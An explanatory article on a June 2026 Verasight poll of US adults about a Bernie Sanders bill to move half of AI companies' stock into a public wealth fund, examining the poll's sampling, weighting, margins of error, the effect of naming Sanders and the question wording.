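# The June 2026 Verasight poll on a public AI wealth fund

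## What is the Verasight poll, and why did it draw attention?

The research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults about artificial intelligence in June 2026. The poll became known for two results. It found 69% support for a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 89% support for making those companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The 89% is from all respondents, but the 69% is from only the 849 who read that "a Senator" had proposed the bill. Support was 64% among the other 841, who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent.

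Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives the full results for 17 questions, most of them unrelated to stock. Respondents said which chatbots they had heard of and how often they used them, how anxious or excited AI made them, and whether they were better or worse off than a year earlier. They also rated whether AI companies do more good than harm, and rated banks, casinos and tobacco companies on the same scale.

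### The firm

Verasight sells survey data, mainly to academic researchers, corporate research teams and investors. It maintains its own panel of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires for small payments, and it says the panel has more than 300,000 Americans. Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, co-founded the firm in 2020 and is its chief data scientist, according to The Org, a directory of company staff. News outlets that covered the poll quoted Benjamin Leff, the chief executive.

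Verasight does some election work. In 2024 it worked with CNN, the polling company SSRS and university researchers on a weekly poll of what Americans were hearing about the presidential candidates. In 2025 it supplied data for an SSRS voter poll that the major US networks used on election night. By Verasight's own analysis, its figures for six races that year came within 1.5% of the results on average.

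Verasight also polls regularly on AI. It surveyed 1,500 Americans on their use of AI in August 2025, 2,840 voters on AI regulation in April 2026, and, in October 2026, respondents on whether AI development should slow down. It has also published several studies of whether language models can stand in for human respondents, with mostly discouraging results. Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

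The firm advertises a perfect transparency score from the Roper Center, an archive of polling data at Cornell. Enns was the archive's executive director from 2015 to 2022, so the endorsement is less independent than it seems. Verasight also belongs to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative, whose members agree to disclose their methods. Disclosure lets outsiders check a poll, but it doesn't show that the poll is accurate.

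Verasight seems to have run the June 2026 survey as its own project. It names no client, and its announcement of the results ends with an invitation to contact the firm about its services.

### Stock, voting shares and dividends

Respondents to the stock-transfer question judged a proposal about "stock" with no further explanation. Stock is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A fund that holds 50 of a company's 100 shares owns half of the company.

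Shares are usually voting shares, which let their owners vote for the board of directors and on certain large matters such as mergers. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive. Companies can also issue shares with several votes each, or with none, so an investor can own half of a company's value but have much less than half of the control. Sanders wants the government to have control as well as ownership. In his speech in the Congressional Record, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), he told the Senate that the government would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

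An owner can make money from stock in two ways. The company may pay a dividend, a sum per share that normally comes out of profit, or the share price may rise and the owner can sell the shares for more than they cost. Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that a government that holds stock gains in the same two ways. Schena is a professor at Tufts University who has studied government investment funds for nearly 20 years.

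Companies do not have to pay dividends, and unprofitable ones rarely do. When Sanders introduced his bill, Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, pointed out that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, were among the most valuable AI companies but were not profitable. A fund could therefore own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have little cash to distribute unless it sold some of them.

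### Public wealth funds and the example of Alaska

A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund (the term Sanders uses), is an investment fund that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. Schena writes that professional investors typically run such a fund under laws that specify where its money comes from and when the government may take money out.

Sovereign wealth funds are common. Munis, citing the bill, reports that 67 countries have one, while the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, cites more than 100 funds worldwide. Both numbers can be right, since a country may have several funds and some belong to states or provinces. Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming each have one. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, is now worth more than $2 trillion.

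The best-known American case is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Sanders presents as a model in his New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. In 1976, Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment to save part of the state's oil wealth. The first deposit was $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), the state body that invests the money.

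The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource* sets out the fund's rules. At least 25% of what the state earns from mineral leases and royalties (the landowner's share from whoever extracts the oil) goes into the fund. For leases issued after 1979, state law raises the share of royalties to 50%. These deposits make up the principal, which the constitution forbids the state to spend. Investment earnings, such as interest, rent, dividends and profits on sales, go into a separate earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend from by a simple majority.

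Another law limits the legislature's annual withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier fiscal years. For the 2027 fiscal year, that average is $79.9 billion, which allows a withdrawal of $4.0 billion. The withdrawal pays for residents' checks and provides more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue, so bigger checks leave less money for public services.

Alaska has paid its residents from the fund since 1982, and the amount varies widely. It peaked at more than $3,200 per person in 2022, then was about $1,300 in 2023, $1,700 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The Juneau Independent (2026) attributes the extra $200 to unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war. The remaining $1,000 matches the 2025 payment, which was the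 lowest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation.

Alaskans call this payment a dividend, which can mislead because a company pays dividends to shareholders in proportion to the shares they hold. Alaska pays eligible residents equal amounts, and they have no shares in the fund to sell. The yearly checks of about $1,000 that Sanders proposes for every American would work like Alaska's.

Reports of the fund's size vary slightly with the date and the method of counting. Schena gives $91 billion. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) reports an audited balance of $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026. The corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* gives a total of $87.9 billion a month later, and a market value of $91.8 billion for the whole portfolio. The $91.8 billion includes money that the fund owes to the state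 budget.

Alaska's fund is only a partial guide to the one Sanders proposes. It saves revenue from oil the state already owned, while his would take shares from private companies, a difference that critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have emphasized. Alaska's fund also holds a mix of investments, with about 35% in publicly traded stocks, about 20% in bonds, and the rest in assets including private companies, real estate and infrastructure. The Sanders fund would start with only AI company stock, so its value would depend on that one industry.

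### From the Senate floor to the news

Sanders announced his plan on the Senate floor on June 1, 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* that he posted a video about it late that day. He had not yet introduced a bill but promised one within weeks. In the meantime, he met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for nearly an hour. According to Munis, Altman agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies but would not support a 50% stake.

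Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4825, on June 18 without cosponsors. The Associated Press, which saw a summary before anyone else, reported that the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax in stock rather than cash into a fund under an independent commission (carried in Newsday, 2026).

Verasight opened its survey that same day and closed it on June 19. The plan had been public for more than two weeks, but the details of the bill were at most a day or so old when people answered. Few respondents can have known much about them.

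Verasight released the results on June 29 in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). A note at the foot of that release dates the fieldwork to June 18–29, which looks like a mistake. The full results give June 18–19, as does the firm's data library in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

Verasight's release was mostly about regulation. It opened with a dispute then under way between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, moved on to the questions about safety testing, and covered the stock transfer last. When the press took up the survey about two weeks later, it led with the stock transfer. The business news channel CNBC ran a report on Sunday, July 12. The same day, the technology site TNW published *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026), which credited CNBC for the story, and Tilo (2026) covered the poll for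 the trade publication Human Resources Director in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. Gizmodo covered it on July 13, and InvestmentNews followed on July 14 with *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Sanders shared the CNBC report on X and cited the 69% as support for his bill, according to an article on the brokerage site Webull.

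Much of the interest came from the size of the proposed fund. Sanders' office estimated that it would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and investors had recently valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion. The poll also provided an easily quoted figure for public support, and TNW presented the result as majority backing for an idea that had sounded radical a year earlier. Both Munis and TNW expected the bill to fail, but some form of public stake already appealed to people well outside Sanders' camp. President Donald Trump had mused about the government owning part of the AI companies, and OpenAI had proposed its own version of a public wealth fund in April.

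## Who was surveyed, and how precise are the results?

Verasight emailed invitations to its existing survey panel, and 1,690 members, all US adults, completed the June questionnaire and passed the firm's quality checks. The 69% figure has a margin of sampling error of about 4 points, wider than the 2.8 points Verasight states for the whole survey. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that people who join survey panels think differently from people who don't.

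### How people join the panel

Verasight recruits members by inviting people at randomly drawn home addresses, texting randomly chosen people, and targeting others online. Online recruitment is the least random because it reaches only people who happen to see an invitation and choose to respond. Verasight does not report what share of the 1,690 respondents came by each route, or how many members it invited to take the poll.

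New members must reply to a text message on a mobile phone registered with a major US carrier. Internet phone numbers don't qualify, which makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. When Verasight recruits people by address, it also confirms that the person who signed up is the one it selected (Verasight, 2026). It asks for government ID only when something looks wrong, such as several accounts on one device, and fewer than 1% of respondents are asked. The firm argues that asking everyone for ID would distort the panel, because about 10% of adults have no current driver's license and many of them are young or poor.

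Members earn points that they can exchange for cash, gift cards or charitable donations. Verasight pays them for every survey it invites them to, even if they don't qualify, so they gain nothing by lying to qualify.

Payment can still tempt people to rush. Verasight removes respondents who fail attention checks, give the same answer all the way down a list ("straight-lining"), or finish in less than 30% of the median time. The firm does not report how many people it removed in June.

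AI agents that fill in questionnaires are a newer worry. Verasight (2026) reports that two outside studies found almost no sign of them in its data. Prolific, a competing survey firm, funded one of the studies, which recruited 5,200 respondents. A competitor has little reason to favor Verasight, although both firms benefit if customers trust online surveys. The problem seems to vary widely between companies. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* covers seven platforms, where between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

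### Weighting

The people who complete a survey never match the population exactly, so pollsters count some of them more than others. If people under 30 were 15% of respondents but 20% of adults, each of them would count as 1.33 people.

Verasight weighted the June sample to match the May 2026 Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, on age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region, and whether people live in a metropolitan area. It also weighted party identification to a three-year average from Pew Research Center's benchmark surveys, and past vote to the 2024 election result.

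The political targets matter for the stock-transfer question because 82% of Democrats supported the proposal in the unnamed version, compared with 59% of Republicans. A sample with too many Democrats would have overstated support.

Weighting by past vote can itself introduce error. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe and Foley found that some people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 no longer say they did. A pollster who sees too few Trump voters will give more weight to those who still say they voted for him. But the people who changed their answer are still in the sample, just not counted as Trump voters, so Trump voters end up overrepresented. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate the error at about 2 points in a typical poll on the House vote, or about 1 point based on Verasight's data alone.

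An error of that size would hardly change the June result. Replacing two Democrats with Republicans in every hundred respondents would lower support for the stock transfer by less than half a point. Verasight also does not say when its members reported their 2024 vote. People who reported it soon after the election would have had less time to change their account of how they voted.

### How a mixed panel compares with a random sample

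Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* calls a panel "probability-based" if the chance of selecting each address or phone number is known. Statisticians can then calculate how far the results are likely to differ from the truth because of luck in who was selected. But nobody knows the chance that a given American will see an online invitation and join Verasight's panel.

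Weighting corrects only the differences that a pollster measures. Suppose people who like answering online surveys are also more comfortable with technology, and this affects what they think of AI companies. Matching them to the population on age and income would not remove the difference. Random samples also have a version of this problem, since many people selected refuse to take part.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a test of how much the recruitment method matters. Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in three randomly recruited panels and three "opt-in" samples of volunteers. When it compared the answers with reliable figures from sources such as government surveys, the opt-in samples were about half as accurate as the random panels.

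Verasight was not part of that test, so Enns, Goranson and colleagues, who all worked for the firm, repeated it on the firm's panel in 2023. They asked 4,047 members about 25 of Pew's 28 benchmarks, including home ownership and military service. Verasight's average error was smaller than that of any of Pew's three opt-in samples, which is encouraging, although the company was evaluating a panel it sells.

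Enns and colleagues report that Verasight was more accurate than at least one of Pew's three random panels more than half of the time. If all four samples were equally good, each should beat at least one of the others about three-quarters of the time, so a score not far above half would mean that Verasight did worse than the random panels. The team describes Verasight's panel as closest to the opt-in samples in cost and type, and accepts that some research needs a random sample.

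Election results provide another check on Verasight's accuracy, and its polls have been close to them. Verasight (2026) reports that its largest error on the winner's lead was 2.6 points in the six 2025 races it analyzed. In the final weeks before the November 2026 midterms, two national polls used its data. The poll for the newsletter *Strength In Numbers* had Democrats ahead by 12 points in the House vote, and the one for the magazine *The Argument* had them ahead by 11. Democrats led by 13.2 points in the votes counted when Verasight made its comparison, while the main polling averages had put their lead at 8.8.

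In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), G. Elliott Morris, who publishes *Strength In Numbers*, checked whether his polls had reached the right people. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had favored Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. The Voter Poll, SSRS's election survey for the major networks, found that actual 2026 voters had favored her by about 5 points. The two sources are not fully independent, because Verasight was also a primary supplier of data to the Voter Poll.

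In the *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), experts from AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, found that most major choices of method had little relation to the size of a poll's error. So Verasight's good results in election polling don't show that its recruitment is better than anyone else's.

Elections are also easier to poll than a proposed stock transfer. Most voters know which party they prefer, and weighting by past vote already brings a poll fairly close to the result. Few people had a settled opinion about giving the public a half stake in the AI companies, and there will be no official count to check the 69% against.

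### The margin of error

Verasight calculates its margin of error with the formula for random samples, so the margin depends on the assumption that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin in percentage points is at most 98 divided by the square root of *n*, which is 2.4 points for 1,690 people.

Verasight states 2.8 points because weighting makes a survey less precise. If some people count double, the result depends more on the luck of who those people were. The design effect measures this loss. It is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

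(2.8 ÷ 2.38)² ≈ 1.4

A design effect of 1.4 means that the 1,690 weighted answers are about as precise as 1,225 answers from a simple random sample. This loss of precision is modest, but larger than in some of Verasight's other work. The design effects in its 2025 election data ranged from 1.12 to 1.33. Morris (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for a poll of about 1,514 people that Verasight supplied in July 2026, which implies a design effect of about 1.1. The June sample seems to have needed more correction through weighting than those samples did.

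The stated margin of error of 2.8 points applies to questions that all 1,690 people answered. About half of them saw each version of the stock-transfer question, so the margin for each version is wider. The table applies the same design effect to smaller groups. Verasight has not published the number of Republicans or of people under 30, so those two rows assume that Republicans made up a third of the half-sample and people under 30 made up a fifth.

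| Group | People | Margin for a simple random sample | Margin with the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,690 | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Unnamed version | 849 | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Sanders version | 841 | 3.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Republicans, unnamed version | about 283 (assumed) | 5.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Under 30, unnamed version | about 170 (assumed) | 7.5 points | 8.8 points |

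With a margin of 4 points, support in the unnamed version was probably between 65% and 73%, so chance in who was sampled cannot explain the majority. These margins are slightly too wide because the formula assumes opinion is evenly split, which is when uncertainty is greatest. The margin is about 3.7 points at 69% support. It is under 2 points for the 89% who supported publishing safety tests, a question that everyone answered.

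Verasight usually recalculates the margin of error when far fewer people answer a question, according to the methods notes in its *AI & Tech*. The June results give only the 2.8-point margin, and applying it to the 69% would make that figure seem more precise than it is.

### Age groups and parties

Verasight's results page breaks answers down only by age. It does not give the number of people in each age group, so nobody outside the firm can calculate the exact margin of error for each group.

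In the unnamed version, support was 81% among people under 30, 69% among those aged 30 to 49, 66% among those aged 50 to 64, and 62% among those 65 and over. If the youngest and oldest groups had about 170 people each, the difference between them would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The gap was 19 points, so the youngest adults probably were more supportive than the oldest. The 3-point gap between the two middle groups could easily be due to chance.

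The 81% figure warrants extra caution. *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (2024) cites work by Pew researchers on how online opt-in polls can mislead, especially about young people and Hispanic adults. Verasight's panel is only partly opt-in, but the company has not shown how many of its youngest respondents were recruited online.

Verasight's June 29 announcement breaks down support by party. For the unnamed version, support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. For the Sanders version, the announcement gives only the Republican figure, 48%. It also describes support as largely even across education and income levels, but gives no numbers.

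If Republicans were a third of the half-sample, their support in the unnamed version was probably between 52% and 66%. Even the low end would be a majority, though a narrower one than the headline figure. Other pollsters make such ranges easy to see. For example, AP-NORC (2026) gives the size and margin of error of each party group in its June poll, such as 456 independents with a margin of 6.5 points.

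The party figures also don't fit the 69% total. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the three party groups would average at least 70.5%, however many independents there were. To get 69%, the sample would need something like 50% Republicans, 30% independents and 20% Democrats. That mix is implausible for a sample weighted to the 2024 vote, which Trump won narrowly. The age figures do average 69% when each age group is weighted by its approximate share of the adult population.

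A fourth group with much lower support, such as people who gave no party, might explain the mismatch, though Verasight doesn't mention one. The mismatch casts little doubt on the 69%, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact party percentages.

### Who paid for the survey

Verasight most likely paid for the June survey and wrote the questions itself, although it has not said so directly. It names no client for the survey, and it usually does when it collects data for someone else, as with Morris's July poll for *Strength In Numbers*. Verasight also lists itself as the sponsor of some of its surveys, including one from May 2026 in its *How Americans saw the 2026 midterms shaping up*. News coverage such as Tilo's article credited the June poll to Verasight alone.

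## What did the stock-transfer question ask, and did naming Sanders matter?

Verasight told respondents in a single sentence that a senator had recently introduced a bill to "require" AI companies to hand over half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public." Respondents could answer strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose or strongly oppose. The version that named Bernie Sanders drew 64% support, 5 points less than the version that didn't. Naming him probably reduced support somewhat, but the gap is slightly too small to rule out chance.

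### The two versions

Verasight randomly assigned respondents to read either "a Senator" or Sanders' name in an otherwise identical question. This is a split-sample experiment, which NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) calls a split-ballot experiment. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that random assignment makes the two groups essentially identical, so a significant difference in their answers must come from the wording.

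| Answer | Unnamed version | Sanders version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% | +3 |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% | −8 |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| **Total support** | **69%** | **64%** | **−5** |

The unnamed column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

Most of the support was mild. When the question didn't name Sanders, 69% of respondents supported the transfer, but 48% supported it only "somewhat" and about one in five supported it strongly. Respondents felt much more strongly about safety testing. Even among people under 30, the least enthusiastic age group, 47% strongly supported making AI companies publish their safety test results.

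Combining the two versions gives 66.5% support, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. This is an average of answers to two slightly different questions, but "about two-thirds" is a fair summary.

### Testing the five-point gap

Verasight reports no significance test for the difference between the versions, but its published figures are enough to calculate one. The first step is to find the sampling variance of each percentage, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample by luck:

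- Unnamed version: 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 849 = 0.000252
- Sanders version: 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 841 = 0.000274

The variance of the gap is the sum of the two, 0.000526. Multiplying that by the design effect of about 1.4, to allow for weighting, gives 0.000736. The square root is 0.027, so the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2.7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that:

1.96 × 2.7 ≈ 5.3 points

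The gap is therefore 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 5.3 points. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 6 or 7 of every 100 surveys like this one, which is just above the usual cutoff for statistical significance of 5 in 100.

The gap is so close to the threshold for significance that small details could change the result. Without the design effect, the margin would be 4.5 points and the gap would count as significant. Verasight also published only whole percentages, so the exact gap could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points, and a gap of 5.4 would pass the test.

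The best estimate of the effect of naming Sanders is still five points, and an effect of 10 points fits the data about as well as an effect of zero. Missing the threshold therefore doesn't show that the name had no effect.

The four answers give a little more evidence of an effect. The share who "somewhat" supported the transfer fell by 8 points when respondents saw Sanders' name, more than the 5.6-point margin of error for that difference. But this was the largest of four differences, and singling it out afterward overstates the evidence. In a chi-squared test of all four answers together, with the same design effect, differences this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

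Strong answers became more common on both sides, rising from 33% of respondents to 39%. Naming Sanders may have strengthened the views of some people who liked him and some who didn't.

### Republicans and the effect of a sponsor's name

Most of the drop seems to have come from Republicans. Their support was 59% when the question didn't name Sanders and 48% when it did. If Republicans were about a third of the sample, that 11-point difference would by itself lower total support by nearly 4 points, but it has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

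This result is easier to believe than the drop in "somewhat support" because it was predictable before seeing the data. But it still depends on party figures that don't quite match the 69% total.

Verasight presents the 48% support among Republicans as a sign of the proposal's bipartisan potential, which is a generous interpretation. Respondents had to either support or oppose the transfer, so about 52% of Republicans opposed it. Naming Sanders seems to have turned a Republican majority in favor into an even split, or perhaps a narrow majority against.

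Political scientists call information about who backs a policy a "cue," and its effect depends heavily on the policy. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran a new one on 34 American policy issues. Effects plausibly varied one-third to two-thirds as much between issues as they did between published studies. So there is no standard effect to compare Verasight's 5 points with.

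In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. Verasight's respondents had only one sentence to go on, so a fuller description of the bill would probably have narrowed the gap between the two versions.

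Some respondents may have recognized the plan as Sanders's from the news even when the question didn't name him. If so, the experiment understates the effect of his name on people who had never heard of the plan.

The 64% figure is probably the better starting point for judging how the public would react to the actual bill, since people will usually hear about it as Sanders' idea. InvestmentNews took it as evidence that the idea appeals beyond any one politician's supporters. That seems right for the public as a whole, but much less certain for Republicans.

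### Support by age

| Age | Unnamed version | Sanders version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 81% | 69% | −12 |
| 30–49 | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| 50–64 | 66% | 61% | −5 |
| 65 and over | 62% | 57% | −5 |

Every age group supported the transfer in both versions of the question, but strong opposition was most common among the oldest respondents. Among people 65 and over, 17% strongly opposed the transfer when Sanders wasn't named and 23% when he was, compared with 4% and 6% of people under 30.

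The 12-point drop among the youngest adults is surprising, because Sanders' presidential campaigns did best with young voters. It may well be due to chance, since each half included only about 170people under 30, which would put the margin of error on that difference at around 11 points, and a large gap in one of four age groups is not very unusual. Most of the 81% support for the unnamed version was also lukewarm, with 58% of people under 30 supporting it "somewhat" and only 23% strongly.

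Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the population, so their 12-point drop accounts for nearly half of the overall 5-point gap. If that drop was a fluke of the group's small sample, the effect of Sanders' name was smaller than 5 points.

### The missing "not sure" answer

The two groups read the same sentence apart from the name, so any flaws in its wording affected the 69% and the 64% alike. Those flaws matter less for the gap between the versions than for the level of support. Most research on such flaws concerns other policies, so it is a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size here.

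One of the most important flaws is that respondents could not say they were unsure. *Some Reflections on 'Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls'* (Groeneman, 2011) recommends leaving out a "don't know" choice only if nearly everyone can be expected to have a view already. Few people can have had a view on such a new bill.

Verasight did let people say they were unsure or didn't know enough on three other questions in the same survey, and many did. When asked about the motives behind AI companies' proposals for regulation, 33% said they were not sure or lacked the information to answer. When asked whether the government or companies should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% were not sure. And when asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a particular model, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

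Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, measured the effect of offering a "don't know" option. They asked 4,810 Americans in an online panel about eight policies, such as the minimum wage and the estate tax. A random half could answer "don't know," and 15% of their answers were "don't know" or skips. The other half could only support, oppose or skip the question, and they skipped 10 times in 19,240 answers.

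Average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% when "don't know" was available. The effect was larger on harder questions. On the estate tax, 38.5% chose "don't know," and the majority for repealing the tax disappeared. On capital gains tax cuts, 20% chose it, and on the other six issues, between about 6% and 13% did. A question about a forced transfer of company stock is probably closer in difficulty to the tax questions than to the one about the minimum wage.

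People with an opinion split in much the same way in both groups. The balance between support and opposition differed by only about 1 point on average, which could be chance. So the lack of a "not sure" choice probably inflated the 69%, but not necessarily supporters' lead over opponents.

If unsure respondents divided like everyone else when they had to choose, the 69% support would have fallen below half had more than about 28% of respondents taken a "not sure" option. If they guessed at random instead, that threshold would be about 38%. The "not sure" shares on Verasight's other questions were 33%, 35% and 56%, so the majority could easily have become a plurality. Under either assumption, supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

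Unsure people may instead have gone with whatever first came to mind, rather than guessing or dividing like everyone else. If that was a dislike of AI companies, most of them would have chosen "support," and the true lead would be smaller. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that people without a real opinion can behave this way. In their experiment, offering "don't know" had the most effect on people with little political knowledge. On the estate tax, it moved that group's balance of opinion by 10 points but barely moved that of well-informed people.

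There is a respectable case for Verasight's decision to leave out a no-opinion option. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analyzed nine experiments and found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose a no-opinion answer. It concluded that offering the option discourages people from working out views they do hold, and many pollsters have left it out since. But the experiments used interviews from around 1990, and the argument is weaker for a proposal that most respondents were seeing for the first time. A follow-up question about how sure people were would have helped, because the "somewhat" and "strongly" answers are only a rough substitute.

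### Costs, benefits and alternatives

Verasight told respondents nothing about what the transfer might cost or why anyone opposed it. Mentioning a drawback can change answers substantially. In a January 2003 experiment that Pew Research Center describes, 68% favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support fell to 43% when the question included the possibility of thousands of casualties among US forces.

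Mentioning financial costs can have a similar effect. In an older analysis of California polling, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, reports that 69% of likely voters supported requiring a third of the state's electricity to come from renewable sources. When the question mentioned extra costs for consumers, 51% opposed the idea. Support for the stock transfer would probably also have been lower if the question had mentioned losses for existing shareholders or less investment in American AI.

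Voters hear these arguments in a real campaign even if a poll omits them. The blog Jabberwocking quotes a 2019 paper on Washington state, where voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. After adjusting for ideology and demographics, the paper estimated that support for the 2018 measure was 20 points lower in Washington than in other states. It found no such gap for eleven other environmental policies and attributed the difference to the campaign.

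Polls have also overestimated support for very liberal and very conservative statewide ballot initiatives, according to research by Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides on initiatives since 1958, described in Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021). This may be because voters fall back on the status quo when a decision is real. Taking half the stock of an industry's largest companies would be a very large change from it.

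Some proposals, however, can still be popular after people read counter-arguments. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 economic policies with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. The 56,000 respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy before choosing a side. According to CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did clearly better than those on ownership and taxes, which the group suggests are among the least familiar ideas. CSAIP also offered no undecided choice, which weakens its results as it does Verasight's.

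Verasight also left out the benefits. It did not tell respondents that Sanders wants the fund to send every American about $1,000 a year, or that the fund would give the public a say in how the companies are run. A promise of yearly checks would presumably have raised support. Omitting the costs and omitting the benefits affect support in opposite directions, and the June data can't show which effect is stronger. The examples from Iraq and California suggest that the costs matter more, at least once opponents start talking about them.

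Respondents could also support or oppose a 50% transfer, but they could not choose a 10% stake, an ordinary tax or stricter safety rules instead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* shows how much the alternative can matter. In that poll of 1,007 likely voters, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to having no rules, while 17% preferred no rules. Only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Some of Verasight's 69% may likewise have wanted the public to get something from AI, but not necessarily half the stock.

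The answer format was less of a problem. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and Pew Research Center says this tendency is strongest among less educated and less informed people. Verasight asked whether respondents supported or opposed the proposal, and naming both sides should limit this tendency. Its published results list "strongly support" first. People taking online surveys slightly favor answers near the top of a list, so if respondents saw the same order, it may have added a little support.

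### Which companies, and whose fund?

Verasight did not define "artificial intelligence companies," so respondents had to supply their own definition. The bill would apply only to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. An earlier question, about what had affected people's finances, may have influenced respondents' definitions. It gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of AI companies and listed Amazon, Google and Meta separately as big technology companies.

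A respondent who remembered those lists might have pictured a transfer from two young companies whose stock few people owned. But half the stock of Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, is worth less than $0.5 trillion, so most of a $7 trillion fund would have to come from much larger companies. Many Americans own shares in those companies through retirement accounts, and some would probably have been warier if Verasight had named those companies. Others may have worried that the bill would hit small startups, and the sales threshold would have reassured them, so the overall effect could go either way.

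The fund's description is more likely to have increased support for the proposal. "A fund owned by the American public" sounds more appealing than a government fund, although the government would hold the shares on the public's behalf. When Schena later restated the question for general readers, he described a "government-run fund."

Experiments on other subjects show that this kind of substitution can change people's answers. Pew Research Center reports that Americans are much more willing to expand "assistance to the poor" than "welfare." In a 2005 survey, 51% favored letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives," but only 44% favored letting doctors assist them in "committing suicide."

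No matching experiment has compared "public" with "government" ownership of AI companies. The nearest comparison is a poll from August 2025, after the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Washington Times (2025) reported that independents favored the US government holding stakes in companies by 52% to 48%. In the version of Verasight's question that didn't name Sanders, 77% of independents supported the transfer. The two polls differ in their dates, their samples and the policies they describe, so the wording can explain at most part of the gap. Respondents in June also didn't oppose government power in general, since 81% would let the federal government block the release of a risky AI system.

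Verasight also avoided the word "tax," although the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the transfer a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock. The word would probably have put some people off, but perhaps not many, since CSAIP found significant support for policies that openly move money from corporations and the wealthiest Americans to workers and families.

### The questions that came before

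If Verasight's results page follows the order of the questionnaire, respondents answered several questions about the dangers of AI before they reached the stock-transfer question. They had rated how anxious AI made them about privacy, jobs and relationships, and how concerned they were about AI helping to build biological weapons, attacking power grids and escaping human control. They had also said whether they thought AI companies propose regulations to protect the public or to help themselves, and whether those companies had left them worse off.

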